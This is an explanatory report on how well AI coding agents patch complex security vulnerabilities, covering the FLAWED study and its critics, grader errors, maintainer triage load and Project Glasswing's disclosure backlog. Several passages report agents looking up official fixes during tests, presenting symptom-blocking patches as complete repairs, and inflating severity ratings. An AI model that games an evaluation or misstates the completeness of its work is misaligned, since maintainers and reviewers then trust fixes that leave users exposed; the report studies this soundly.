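In the first two tests of the eight models, Liu and colleagues supplied only the files that the official patch had changed. Although this told the models which files to edit, they missed more of the places that needed changing than when they had to find the files themselves. Reading the rest of the repository seems to have helped them notice related operations, and it also helped them understand the code they were editing. For example, a repair in XWiki, a platform for building wikis, had to check whether an administrator had disabled a user's account. XWiki records this in a field called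 `active`, defined in a file that the official patch didn't change. Kimi K2.7-Code hadn't seen that file and wrote a check for a field called `disabled`, which doesn't exist.

The difference between the two agents is less informative because it is based on only 12 incomplete patches from Claude Code and 4 from Codex, and some of these are repeated attempts at the same flaw.

Among 588 patches that preserved normal behaviour but failed to stop the attack, 81% applied a rule that was wrong or only partly right, and 46% left out at least one place that needed the fix. Some did both. In SecProbe, however, incomplete coverage was the most common type of failure. Each SecProbe task combines several flaws, so an agent has more to overlook. Luo and colleagues also assigned each failure one main cause, while Liu and colleagues could assign several.

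The coverage figures probably understate how often patches are incomplete, because the team counted every patch that passed the tests as complete. The tests follow the attack described in the original report, so a patch could pass them and still leave a related request open to attack. A language model labelled only the patches that had failed a test. Those labels seem reliable, since three doctoral students who checked a sample of 108 agreed with the model on coverage every time.

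Developers also miss places that need fixing, and a model's patch can be more complete than theirs. The official fix for CVE-2023-31066 in Apache InLong, a system for moving data between applications, stopped the reported attack but left another access-control flaw in place. One model's patch closed both. The second flaw had gone unnoticed for more than three years and received its own identifier, CVE-2026-63040, after researchers reported it. Liu and colleagues describe the model's success as incidental, so it is weak evidence that models deliberately search for related flaws. However, if the developers' patch had been the standard for a complete repair, the additional protection would have wrongly looked like an unnecessary edit.

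## Complex fixes under correct and incorrect guidance: the FLAWED study and its critics

People who ask an agent to fix a vulnerability often include a guess about its cause or how to repair it, and the guess may be wrong. In August 2026 Off-by-1 Labs, a new research team at the password-manager company 1Password, published *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, a study that varied this guidance. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had two leading models write thousands of patches for six difficult vulnerabilities. FLAWED stands for "Fix-Like Artifacts with Embedded Defects" and is also the name of the team's testing software. The results made headlines and then drew heavy criticism.

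### Six recent flaws and 6,480 patches

The six vulnerabilities were in widely used open-source software:

| Software | What an attacker could do | Disclosed in 2026 | Severity (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring AI, a Java toolkit for AI applications | Run code without logging in | 26 March | 9.8 |
| ActiveMQ, which passes messages between programs | Run code after logging in | 7 April | 8.8 |
| Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent | Run code by planting instructions for the agent | 23 April | 10.0 |
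| Linux kernel ("Copy Fail") | Gain full control from an ordinary account | 29 April | 7.8 |
| Chrome | Escape the browser's protective sandbox | 12 May | 8.3 |
| Exim, a mail server | Run code without logging in | 12 May | 9.8 |

The team chose recent vulnerabilities so that the fixes were unlikely to be in the models' training data. Each official fix also had to touch several files, functions or code paths, so a change to two functions in one file would qualify. The study included no simple vulnerabilities for comparison, so its results can't show how much the complexity of the fixes lowered the scores.

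The study tested Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code and ChatGPT 5.5 in Codex. Each agent worked in three modes, in which it produced a patch in a single pass, could revise the patch with the help of a validator, or explored freely. The team also wrote nine prompts for each vulnerability, which imitated different developers' writing styles and varied in their instructions, the tool output they included, and how complete and correct their information was. Each model made 20 attempts with every combination of mode and prompt, or 540 per vulnerability, for 6,480 attempts in all.

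A model then read the record of each attempt for signs that the agent had looked up the official fix. The team excluded 400 attempts that showed such signs, because looking up the fix tended to raise the success rate. That left 6,080 patches.

Both models graded every patch, including the ones they had written themselves, but without the record of how the patch came about. The team averaged the two grades because the models judged their own work differently. The grades put each patch in one of five classes:

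| Outcome | Share of patches |
|---|---|
| Closes the vulnerability and changes nothing else | 26.0% |
| Closes it but wrongly changes the program's behaviour | 20.1% |
| Leaves it open | about 49.4% |
| Closes it but adds a new vulnerability | about 2.4% |
| Leaves it open and adds a new vulnerability | about 2.1% |

1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) gives the first two figures and a total of 53.9% for the other three classes. Yamashita (2026) reports for the Japanese news site ITmedia that 51.5% of the patches left the original vulnerability open and 4.5% added a new one, which determines how that total splits among the three classes.

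Behaviour changes in the second class included rejecting valid inputs and replacing a list of permitted values with a list of forbidden ones. Some news reports counted these patches as successes. CyberScoop's *More than half of AI-generated patches are broken* reported a 47% success rate and described those patches as introducing no new problems. By the team's definition, the rate was 26%.

Fix rates varied widely among the six vulnerabilities, so the average depends heavily on which ones were chosen, despite the large number of patches. Twenty more attempts at the Exim vulnerability would improve the estimate for Exim but would barely help predict results for other mail servers. Replacing one vulnerability that agents never fix with one they fix 90% of the time would raise the six-vulnerability average by 15 percentage points. The 26.0% average is therefore precise for these six vulnerabilities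 but only a very rough estimate for complex vulnerabilities in general.

Each attempt cost an average of $2.11 with ChatGPT 5.5 and $2.81 with Opus 4.8, including automatic validation. At a 26% success rate, model fees come to about $8 and $11 per clean patch. Reviewing the patches to find the clean ones costs more. Mierczuk and colleagues argue that reviewers need to understand the code about as well as they would to write a correct patch.

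### Fragile fixes

Some patches that close a vulnerability leave the dangerous code in place and only block the path to it. 1Password calls these patches fragile, and they made up more than a third of the patches in the first two classes.

The Spring AI vulnerability is its main example. The program passed text from users to an evaluator, a component that reads text as an expression and computes the result, so a malicious expression could run an attacker's code. Both models often "escaped" certain characters, marking them so that the evaluator treats them as ordinary text. That may stop the input in the PoC, but a different input may still reach the unsafe evaluator. The correct fix replaces it with a restricted evaluator that can't perform dangerous operations.

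The two repairs resemble the mruby case, where an agent added a check in the virtual machine and left the faulty compiler alone. Unlike that check, a fragile patch may close every known path. Whether a grader should accept it depends on how likely someone is to find another path, and that is a matter of judgement. *Closing the gap between assumption and reality*, the 1Password lab's web page, counts only 17% of all patches as robust, after removing the fragile ones from the 26%.

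### What the agents were told

Correct guidance improved the patches somewhat, and incorrect guidance made them much worse. 1Password reported that 31% of patches were clean when the prompt contained only carefully checked information about the vulnerability and its fix, compared with 15% when the prompt was wrong about the root cause or the direction of the fix.

Yamashita reports that, in the revised edition of the paper, 24.7% of the patches were clean when the agent had no advice about the fix, but only 7.4% were when it had a plausible but wrong suggestion. In some runs the agent followed the suggestion even though its own tool calls had turned up evidence against it.

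These figures give a rough estimate of when a developer should offer the agent a suggested fix. If the suggestion is correct with probability *p*, the expected share of clean patches is 31*p* + 7.4(1 − *p*) percent. This exceeds the 24.7% for no suggestion only if *p* is above about 0.73. On these numbers, a developer who is less sure than that would do better to describe the failure and leave the fix to the agent. The threshold could be quite different for other vulnerabilities, and the vetted prompts may have contained useful facts besides the suggested fix.

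A third version of the comparison is harder to reconcile with the others. Davi Ottenheimer's critique on the blog flyingpenguin cites the August paper for a fix rate of 65.0% with correct guidance and 15.2% with wrong guidance. The 65.0% may include patches that closed the vulnerability but changed behaviour, or may come from a narrower group of prompts. This affects the dispute over the headline number, because misleading prompts explain about five points of the shortfall if correct guidance brings clean patches only to 31%, but most of it if correct guidance brings them to 65%.

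The results fit the localisation experiments on ordinary bugs by Shi, Yang and Chen, where correctly describing the cause raised scores by a few points. 1Password also tested wrong descriptions, which those experiments didn't include, and wrong information seems to lower success by more than correct information raises it. This also matters for systems such as EviRepair, in which one agent writes the patch from other agents' diagnosis.

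### The graders' mistakes

Ottenheimer's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (flyingpenguin, 2026) is the harshest criticism of the study. Its strongest points are about the graders and come from the later pages of the study's own paper.

The models' grades matched the researchers' review of the patches 65.9% of the time. Some mismatches may be mild, such as a disagreement over whether a change in behaviour was an error, but every headline figure depends on these grades. The same two models also wrote and graded the patches, so a mistake that both tend to make could go unnoticed.

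The graders treated the developers' official fixes as correct, but the first fix for the Linux vulnerability contained an off-by-one error (a miscount by one position), which the kernel developers corrected in the next commit. The researchers compared the patches with the corrected code and found the same error in 248 of them, 129 by ChatGPT and 119 by Claude. The graders had caught 24 of these errors.

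For the Chrome vulnerability, about 40% of the patches that used the right overall design only moved the use-after-free into a callback, a function that runs later. The graders marked many of these patches as clean.

Ottenheimer's conclusion that 1Password published figures it knew to be false goes too far, since the researchers described the errors in the same paper, although they put the uncorrected figures in the abstract. Both errors made the models look better than they were. Had the graders caught all 248 kernel errors, the share of patches with a new vulnerability would have been about 8% instead of 4.5%, and the share of clean patches would probably have been lower too. The graders may also have marked down good patches for differing from the official fix, and nobody has published an estimate of how often that happened.

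The study's lack of a human baseline is a more serious problem for its message. It didn't have experienced developers fix the six vulnerabilities under the same conditions, so we can't tell whether 26% is poor. Ottenheimer notes that the paper does describe two fixes by people, both faulty. One is the kernel fix, and the other is a patch in freenginx, a version of the web server nginx, that left a way for a client to crash the server. Two cases can't establish a failure rate, but the many incomplete official fixes that Iranmanesh and colleagues found suggest that people would score well below 100% on a strict test.

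### Why 86% and 26% can both be right

On 15 September 2026, the security company Trail of Bits published a review by Naik titled "1Password's AI patching benchmark is misleading". Wheeler includes its main figures in *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI*, a guide from the Open Source Security Foundation. Naik found that some prompts contained instructions to apply the wrong fix and others prohibited testing. The models also ran at their default reasoning settings, medium for ChatGPT 5.5 and high for Opus 4.8, although higher settings were available.

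Naik then counted how many patches blocked the supplied PoC, excluding attempts that appeared to have used the official fix. The total was 2,634 of 3,067 (86%), which Naik says is far too generous as a measure of repair.

Most of the distance between the two numbers comes from what counts as success:

| What the patch had to do | Share | Patches counted |
|---|---|---|
| Block the supplied PoC | 86% | 3,067 |
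| Close the vulnerability without adding another | 46.1% | 6,080 |
| Also preserve the program's behaviour | 26.0% | 6,080 |
| Also remove the unsafe operation itself | 17% | 6,080 |

The first row covers about half as many patches as the others, so a different mix of patches may explain some of the drop to the second row. But a large drop also occurred in PatchBench, where agents blocked the PoC in far more tasks than they solved.

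The 86% figure covers only the path to the vulnerability used in the PoC, and it counts patches that broke normal behaviour as successes. Both problems are large for vulnerabilities whose fixes have several parts.

The 26% rate is an average over nine prompts that the researchers chose, and it doesn't measure what an agent could do under better conditions. Nobody knows how often real requests contain wrong information or forbid testing. A developer who supplies an accurate report and lets the agent run tests shouldn't expect the same rate.

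It is less clear whether more reasoning would have helped. Agents on PatchBench gained little from a higher spending limit, but raising that limit isn't the same as raising the reasoning setting. A newer model might have helped more. CyberScoop noted at the time that 1Password hadn't tested Anthropic's Mythos or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the stronger models then available to selected organisations.

Both studies tested Claude Code with Opus 4.8. It solved 56.8% of PatchBench's tasks, about twice the 26% average clean rate in the FLAWED study. PatchBench gave agents a working PoC and no misleading advice, and its automatic checks could accept a fragile patch. Either difference could explain part of the gap, so PatchBench doesn't show that 1Password's figure is wrong, but it does make that figure a poor estimate of how often such an agent fixes difficult memory errors under ordinary conditions.

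### Rigour and conflicts of interest

Hussain (2026), in *FLAWED's Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research*, criticizes the FLAWED paper's presentation more than its numbers. FLAWED states that there is very little prior work in its area and cites 19 sources, mostly company blog posts, whereas the PatchBench paper cites 73. FLAWED also omits Meta's AutoPatchBench. Hussain found arithmetic errors and a diagram without the markings its caption describes. The "peer review" mentioned in FLAWED was a reading by three people from the industry, who are thanked by name in the paper.

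These are signs of haste, and none shows that a result is wrong. But neglecting earlier work weakened the study's method, since a debugger check like AutoPatchBench's would have reduced its reliance on the models' judgments.

Bressers (2026) was more favourable, praising the paper's scientific approach when introducing a podcast interview with a co-author, *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet*, a month after Trail of Bits published its critique.

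Several of the people involved have a stake in the answer. 1Password sells security products, and its lab's web page shows the study's figures alongside links to product demonstrations. Trail of Bits works with OpenAI on Patch the Planet, a programme to fix open-source software, and the paper includes a case study that criticises two of the programme's patches. According to Hussain, who used to work at Trail of Bits, all three authors also worked there immediately before their current jobs. Much of Ottenheimer's post consists of unrelated complaints about 1Password.

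None of this settles who is right, but readers can check the evidence instead of judging motives. 1Password released the testing software and all 6,480 patches, including the 400 it excluded. Anyone can repeat the comparison that found the kernel error in 248 patches, because it doesn't use the graders.

### The October revision

1Password updated its account on 26 October 2026. The paper's title now refers to "LLM-Generated Patches for Complex, Novel Vulnerabilities", while the original referred to frontier models' patches in general. The new paper title answers the complaint, which Wheeler repeats, that news summaries left out the restriction to complex vulnerabilities. Hoodlet had included the restriction in an August summary quoted by SecurityBrief UK, but the original title hadn't. The blog post's title is now about the quality of the information that models receive. According to a note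 on the post, Hoodlet is not an author of the October updates.

The post still gives headline rates of 26.0%, 20.1% and 53.9%, and now explains that they cover prompts of mixed accuracy. It doesn't mention the 65.9% agreement between the graders and the researchers.

The original hypothesis also differs between the two accounts. In the August paper, the researchers expected the models to fail, or to add a new vulnerability, more than 30% of the time. In the current post, they expected a success rate above 67%. The result confirms the first expectation but contradicts the second. The discrepancy does not affect the data, but it makes it hard to know what the team predicted.

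In reply to its critics, 1Password says it modelled constraints developers plausibly face, such as default settings, limited budgets and mistaken advice. It accepts that these constraints may have limited the agents' performance, and suggests testing next whether stronger verification changes the outcome. Anthropic, which 1Password consulted, recommended checking patches by running them rather than inspecting them, and having experts do the final review.

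Agents repaired the path shown in the PoC but missed a neighbouring path with the same mistake, or missed related code in another file. This finding depends least on the disputed grades because it comes from reading the patches. It matches what Luo and colleagues saw in SecProbe and what Zhang and colleagues saw in the contest flaws.

The effect of wrong guidance probably holds up too, though its size is uncertain. Random grading errors tend to shrink a difference between two groups of patches and rarely create one, so they would have to be systematically biased to account for the drop from 24.7% to 7.4%. Such a bias could exist if wrong suggestions led agents to write patches that looked unlike the official fix, and graders who used that fix as their standard judged them too strictly. An exploit test covering all the known paths would settle the question for the existing patches.

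A rerun with stronger models would be harder to interpret. The official fixes for all six vulnerabilities have been public since the spring, and thousands of attempted patches are also public, so a later model may have been trained on them. A fair repeat would need new vulnerabilities, which the testing software accepts.

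## From proposed patch to merged fix

After a patch passes every automatic check, a maintainer, one of the people responsible for the project, still has to merge it, which means accepting it into the official code. The patch protects users only once the project publishes a new version and they install it. Before anyone writes a patch, maintainers also have to triage incoming reports, deciding which describe real flaws and how urgent each one is. They usually keep a serious flaw private until the fix is ready.

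Models have mostly sped up the start of this process. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet*, an account of a joint programme with OpenAI, describes how GPT-5.5-Cyber built a fuzzing setup for a heavily reviewed C library in under a day, a job the company estimates would have taken one of its experts two to three weeks. The company now considers finding flaws easier than confirming them, judging their severity, writing patches that maintainers will accept and coordinating disclosure.

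### Triage

The developer Willy Tarreau, quoted in Willison (2026), says the Linux kernel's security mailing list received two or three reports a week about two years ago. Worthless AI-generated reports raised that to around ten a week, and since the start of 2026 the list has received five to ten a day. Most of the new reports are correct, so they need a fix as well as a reply, and the kernel team has had to bring in more maintainers. Almost every day, the list now receives duplicate reports of a bug from different people using different tools.

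AI tools can do some of the sorting. Trail of Bits found that even simple ones spot duplicates well when they compare the affected lines of code. Filtering out false alarms and judging severity are harder, because models rate nearly everything as critical unless told what the project considers serious. Results were best for projects that had written this down, such as the Python cryptography project pyca.

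Anthropic's Project Glasswing shows how far off a model's severity ratings can be. Since April 2026, Anthropic and its partners have used the company's Mythos models to search important software for flaws, and Anthropic lists some of the findings in a public ledger. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compares the findings that both Claude and the software's maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%.

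VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives the outcome of 34 published reports on curl from Anthropic's scanner. The curl project rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity and had yet to assess nine. Since 26 October, curl has accepted reports of low and medium severity only as public issues, because it was receiving so many.

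GitHub and its owner Microsoft tried doing the triage for maintainers. Wolf and Cochran (2026) report in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* that the pilot of Microsoft's system MDASH reduced thousands of raw findings to 99 private reports to six projects. At most about one finding in twenty therefore reached a maintainer. The team that built MDASH includes several members of Team Atlanta, according to Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* (2026).

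The Taiwanese news service 商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026) describes a Microsoft and GitHub trial of suggested fixes for open-source projects. A Microsoft model scanned the code, and GitHub's security researchers removed duplicates. Seven Microsoft researchers then confirmed the remaining flaws by hand and worked out a fix for each before contacting the project. The human checking took about two days per project.

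### Private disclosure

For most projects on GitHub, the process starts with a private report that only the repository's administrators can see, as Alpha-Omega's *Handling Your First GHSA* (GitHub Security Advisory) explains. Evans (2026), in *Private vulnerability reporting is reshaping open source security on GitHub*, finds that more projects are accepting private reports and that researchers are submitting them in record numbers.

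By convention, the finder publishes a flaw 90 days after discovering it, or about 45 days after a patch appears if the patch comes sooner. Anthropic follows this convention, according to its 22 May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026). The delay gives maintainers time to write a fix and users time to install it, but someone else may find the same flaw in the meantime. Garrity counted 18 findings in the ledger that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. Between September and November, the number of findings marked as duplicates rose from 2 to about 1,670.

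OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* update of October 2026 describes a larger case involving two critical flaws in the programming language PHP. The security company Calif found one with GPT-5.6 Sol, and another company, Wiz, independently found and reported both. PHP's maintainers led the work on the fixes and the release, while OpenAI, Wiz, Cloudflare and others prepared protections for websites before the flaws became public. Although the discovery was fast, the response took about two months.

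Keeping a patch private until release may also make a multi-file fix harder to get right, because the few people who see it may not include the developer who knows one of the changed files best.

### Reviewing a patch that spans files

One ImageMagick maintainer in the MDASH pilot used to need 30 minutes to an hour just to understand a security report. At that rate, understanding the average project's 16 or 17 reports would take one to two working days. The maintainer found that checked reports with a suggested fix took much less time.

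A suggested fix saves less time when it spans several files. Suppose a patch adds a length argument to a function and changes callers in four files. The compiler catches any caller the patch missed, but not one that passes the wrong length. The reviewer therefore has to work out where the length comes from in each file.

A fix is harder to review when the same flaw occurs in several places, because a diff shows only the places that changed. For the PHP closure flaw, a patch to just one of the two faulty routines would look correct. To notice the omission, the reviewer would have to search the engine for other code that builds closures, which is much the same work as finding the root cause.

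The experiment by Iannone and colleagues tested a much easier kind of review. Participants had less than ten minutes per patch, including the questionnaire. They saw the affected methods but not the rest of the project, so they could not have searched other files for places the patch had missed.

Their preference for clear patches that looked easy to install is sensible when both patches are right, but it could lead them to choose a one-line guard over a correct change to four files. The experiment didn't test this. Iannone and colleagues recommend that repair tools explain their patches clearly and follow the project's coding practices. When a flaw is repeated in several places, an explanation would probably help most if it listed the places the agent had checked, since a reviewer can verify a list faster than compile one.

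In its October guide, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF, 2026) warns developers never to trust AI patches blindly. It advises them to run automated tests on every patch and have a person review it before merging. If the FLAWED study's rate of 26% clean patches is roughly typical for complex flaws, a reviewer would read about four patches for each clean one.

The foundation also recommends separating the search for flaws from the step that confirms them, because an agent doing both often dismisses real vulnerabilities. After each fix, developers should add a regression test, a static-analysis rule or a fuzzing setup so that the flaw can't return unnoticed. For a mistake repeated across files, the static-analysis rule is probably the most useful because it can flag the same pattern wherever it occurs, while a test usually covers one known path.

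### Agents that send patches to developers

OSS-Fuzz has found more than 13,000 vulnerabilities, and people still write most of the fixes. One research team adapted AutoCodeRover, an agent designed for ordinary bugs, to help repair such flaws. The adapted agent runs the proof-of-concept (PoC) input and collects the code involved in the failure, rather than starting from a written bug report. It produced plausible patches for 61% to 72% of past OSS-Fuzz flaws and did about as well on flaws that were still open. Developers have merged several of its patches into widely used projects. A merged patch is better evidence of a correct fix than a merely plausible patch, because a maintainer has accepted it.

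PatchIsland, Team Atlanta's patching system, connects repair directly to the fuzzer. It discards crashes it judges to be duplicates and sends each remaining one to a set of agents, which try one after another until one produces a patch that passes the checks. The patch then goes to the project's bug tracker for a developer to review. Kim and colleagues report that the system repaired 84 of 92 flaws in their own tests. During the contest final, it also patched a previously unknown flaw in PDFBox, and its patch was identical to the one the maintainer adopted.

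Discarding duplicates spares developers from reading the same fix twice. But the sprawling patches that PatchIsland's merging can produce would be harder to review.

In October 2025, Google DeepMind announced that its repair agent, CodeMender, had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects in six months. The company's researchers reviewed every patch before submitting it. The total has probably grown since then.

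Patch the Planet assigns engineers to work with project maintainers. In its first week, in June 2026, the engineers opened 64 pull requests (proposed changes that a maintainer can merge) and filed 51 issues across 19 projects. Maintainers soon merged 37 of the pull requests and closed 19 of the issues with a fix. These counts include new tests, scanning tools and ordinary features, so they aren't counts of repaired vulnerabilities.

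The web library aiohttp was the quickest to merge fixes. Trail of Bits privately reported a group of flaws, and the maintainers wrote and merged all eight fixes themselves within hours, so a model couldn't have saved them much time on the code. Other projects may be slower mainly because nobody is free to deal with the reports.

The programme's website now lists 2,036 potential bugs in 70 codebases. Trail of Bits sorts them into 466 with a merged fix, 213 with a fix awaiting a decision and 1,357 labelled "reported + confirmed". The last group probably contains every report without a submitted fix, not just confirmed bugs, because the three groups add up to the total and the total includes reports that maintainers closed during triage. Maintainers have merged 69% of the fixes submitted so far, but two-thirds of the reports have no submitted fix.

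The list also shows how much the counts depend on what is considered a separate bug. Dozens of entries concern Scapy, a Python tool for reading network traffic, and each describes a malformed message in some protocol that stops a whole capture. These are closer to a single flaw that can be triggered in many ways if one central change would fix them all, but if each protocol needs its own fix, the maintainers have dozens of small patches to review.

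### Which reports lead to fixes

The table compares these programmes with Glasswing and KIberschutz, a smaller search service. The figures for the last two come from KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German article whose publisher runs KIberschutz.

| Programme | Projects | Reports | Fixed | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KIberschutz | 15 | 120 | about 96 | 80% |
| MDASH pilot, 15 November | 6 | 99 | 55 | 56% |
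| Patch the Planet, undated | 70 | 2,036 | 466 | 23% |
| Project Glasswing, 2 November | 680 | 5,087 | 629 | 12% |

The number of reports per project doesn't explain the differences, because Glasswing sent each project only seven or eight on average. The two programmes with the highest shares checked every finding by hand first. They were also small, and the MDASH projects had taken part in a GitHub funding programme, so their maintainers may have had more time. None of the figures measures how often maintainers accept a patch written by a model, because maintainers may have written some of the fixes themselves.

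### Project Glasswing's backlog

Glasswing offers the largest public record of what happens after a model finds a flaw. In its May update, Anthropic wrote that progress was now limited by people's capacity to verify, disclose and patch flaws rather than by discovery. Its model had found 23,019 suspected flaws in more than 1,000 open-source projects and rated 6,202 of them high or critical in severity. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of those and judged 1,587 to be real and 1,094 to be high or critical.

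Anthropic had reported 530 high or critical flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75 (14%). *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) quotes the totals for all severities on the same day as 1,596 reported and 97 patched. Maintainers had therefore patched only 22 (2%) of the 1,066 less serious flaws, so they were probably dealing with the worst ones first.

| | 22 May | Early September | 2 November |
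|---|---|---|---|
| Suspected flaws found | 23,019 | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | – | 5,087 |
| Patched, by Anthropic's dashboard | 97 | 421 | 629 |
| Marked as fixed in the ledger | – | 202 | 217 |

VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, concludes from the ledger that Anthropic added almost 12,000 findings in two months but only 15 fixes. The dashboard shows 208 more patches over the same period. KIberblick explains that the dashboard counts every flaw whose maintainers have published a fix, whether or not they replied to the report. The dashboard is therefore the better guide to how many flaws are closed. Even so, the number of reported flaws without a known patch rose from 1,499 in May to 4,458 in November.

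Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches in May. Most reports were less than 90 days old, some projects patch without announcing it, and maintainers were overloaded. Several had asked Anthropic to slow down.

The first reason no longer applies to the early reports. By 2 November, all 1,596 flaws that Anthropic had reported by 22 May were more than 160 days old. Even if all 629 patches were for these flaws, about 60% of the flaws would still have had no known patch. Some of the rest may be duplicates, rejected reports or flaws that projects fixed without announcing it, but overload probably accounts for many.

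Anthropic also reported that a high or critical flaw takes two weeks to patch on average. If that average covers only flaws that maintainers had already patched, it is too low, because 455 of the 530 flaws were still open.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Schneier (2026) found it strange that almost none of the flaws had a patch and thought there was "something fishy about the data". Schneier also objected that Anthropic expected people to trust it without details. Overloaded maintainers are enough to explain the low patch count, so it isn't a sign of anything improper. The complaint about transparency has held up better, because Anthropic has published only about a fifth of the findings, and Garrity found that the company's separate lists of CVEs, advisories and fixes don't agree.

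Anthropic's claim that 94.2% of findings are real applies only to the 6,376 findings that outside firms had checked, about 17% of the total. The 94.2% includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers decline to fix.

In October, Anthropic began sending vulnerability reports without human review to open-source projects that ask for them (Kovacs, *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers*, 2026). People had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities, according to *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (Anthropic, 2026). Maintainers who opt in get the reports sooner but have to do the triage themselves.

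Companies that repair their own code move much faster. In the three weeks after Anthropic released a scanning and repair tool for business customers, those customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities, over 20 times the number of open-source patches from Glasswing at that point. Anthropic attributes the difference largely to companies being able to change their own code without coordinating with volunteers. The figure doesn't show how many of the patches were correct.

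### Release and installation

A merged fix protects users only once it is in a version they can install. By 15 November, maintainers in the MDASH pilot had fixed 55 flaws, but only 14 of the fixes had reached an official release.

Browser makers have an advantage here because they write the fix, publish the release and deliver the update themselves. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Fixes to libraries reach users less directly. Qt and other programs contain copies of MD4C's code, which a repair agent working in MD4C's repository doesn't change. Each of those projects has to take the fix and publish its own release.

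The last step is for users and network operators to install the fix. Anthropic urges developers to make updates easier to install, and network operators to test and deploy them faster, because models have also cut the time attackers need to exploit a flaw. Organisations test updates because a fix can break something they depend on. That caution is reasonable for patches written by models, since the strongest agents on PatchBench failed its behaviour checks more often than its security checks.

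## Security consequences of automated repair

When developers publish a fix, attackers can compare the old code with the new, work out what the mistake was and attack people who haven't updated. If the fix is incomplete, they may also be able to attack people who have updated.

### Partial fixes

A patch that closes the reported code path but leaves a related one open still shows attackers where to look. Developers may also close the ticket and stop looking. Markovic (2026), in *Incomplete security patches show hackers where to look next*, reports the view of Oren Yomtov, a researcher at Terra Security, that such a patch reveals both the vulnerable code and what the defender thought the bug was.

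In March 2026, the developers of the webmail program Roundcube patched a flaw that let attackers make the server send requests to other machines. The patch blocked links to private network addresses but missed other ways of writing the same addresses, and these gaps led to three more CVEs, in May, July and August. Microsoft had a similar problem with a Windows flaw that the hacking group APT28 was already using. It released a patch in February, and the company Akamai found a way around it. Attackers also used this bypass, which Microsoft fixed in April.

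Yomtov searched every published CVE and every GitHub-reviewed advisory for notices that an earlier fix was incomplete. The share of open-source fixes on GitHub with such a notice had been low and steady for years, then rose about eightfold in 2026.

The count doesn't separate patches by author, so it can't show whether patches written by models caused the rise in 2026. It also includes only the broken fixes that someone has noticed, and more people with better tools now study each patch. Fixes for flaws that attackers are known to exploit are found to be broken about four times as often as other fixes from the same vendors, which Yomtov attributes to the extra attention. Extra attention could also explain much of the rise in 2026.

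The best argument for partial fixes is that they usually stop the known attack. In 2023, the developers of the learning platform Chamilo blocked access to the folders where an attacker could upload files, then released a proper fix 16 days later. Waiting for the proper fix would not have made anyone safer. But the developers knew the first change was a stopgap, while an agent that guards against a symptom usually presents its patch as a complete repair.

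### How often people's fixes are incomplete

Qi, Li and Wang (2026), in *Why Not Fix It Once and for All?*, studied 25,113 CVEs with public patches in open-source software, recorded up to May 2025. Of these, 1,646 had more than one patch. The most common reason, in 830 cases, was that developers had to fix different versions or projects separately. But in 641 cases, about 2.6% of all the CVEs studied, the first patch was incomplete, and in 119 it introduced a bug.

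Reports often describe a single attack path, so developers, like repair agents, patch that one and find the others later. In other cases they find the right place but get the check wrong. One Linux kernel patch set an upper limit on a count but stored the count as a number that could be negative, so some bad values still passed. The complete fix came 18 days later.

The table shows how long it took to get from the first patch to the last, for the cases where Qi and colleagues give an interval:

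| Time from first to last patch | Incomplete first patch | First patch introduced a bug | Same fix for several versions or projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under a day | 336 | 48 | 556 |
| 1 to 30 days | 145 | 43 | 137 |
| 30 to 360 days | 33 | 5 | 50 |
| Over 360 days | 4 | 1 | 10 |

About a third of the incomplete fixes stayed incomplete for more than a day. An attacker who reads the fix for one version can also look for the same mistake in versions that haven't been fixed yet.

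Delays were longer in the Linux kernel. In work finished in 2022, Liu, Zhang and colleagues searched 17 databases and found 26 defective security fixes (*Characteristics, Root Causes, and Detection of Incomplete Security Bug Fixes*, 2025). Developers corrected most of them after 50 to 200 days, and one after more than four years. In some cases developers had inferred the wrong cause from the crash, and in others they understood the cause but missed similar code elsewhere. One patch corrected a mistake in several of the kernel's file systems but not in tmpfs.

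Qi and colleagues cite earlier research that found 12% of security fixes to be defective. Their own figure of 2.6% is much lower, partly because the 12% includes patches that add a new flaw. They could also count only follow-up patches listed in the same CVE record, and a correction in the kernel often gets its own CVE.

Neither figure is directly comparable with models' failure rates, because both count only mistakes that somebody noticed later, whereas researchers who grade models' patches check every one. People's true failure rate on difficult flaws may be closer to the 40% that Iranmanesh and colleagues found when they tried new PoCs on official fixes. Models' rates in the FLAWED study are also hard to compare, because the team chose flaws that were difficult to fix.

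Automatic tools could in principle catch a partial fix before release. Qi and colleagues tested seven older machine-learning detectors on code from before and after the final patch, and all seven were right less than half the time. They excluded large language models because those might have seen the fixes in training, so the result is weak evidence about current agents.

Liu and colleagues had some success with a narrower method. Their program looks for patches that make the same edit in many similar components, and a person then checks whether any component lacks the edit. They found two incomplete fixes among the patches for 1,615 kernel CVEs. In one case, developers had corrected the code for a dozen processor types in 2017. The next year, other developers added support for a new processor type, NDS32, by reusing old code that lacked the correction. No review of the original patch could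 have caught this, because the kernel didn't support NDS32 yet.

### From patch to attack

Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist who helps maintain the programming language OCaml, published a proposed fix for an OCaml web library in August 2026. Within about ten minutes, Madhavapeddy's own web server was receiving requests probing for the same kind of flaw, according to *Just a rumour of a bug is enough* (Willison, 2026).

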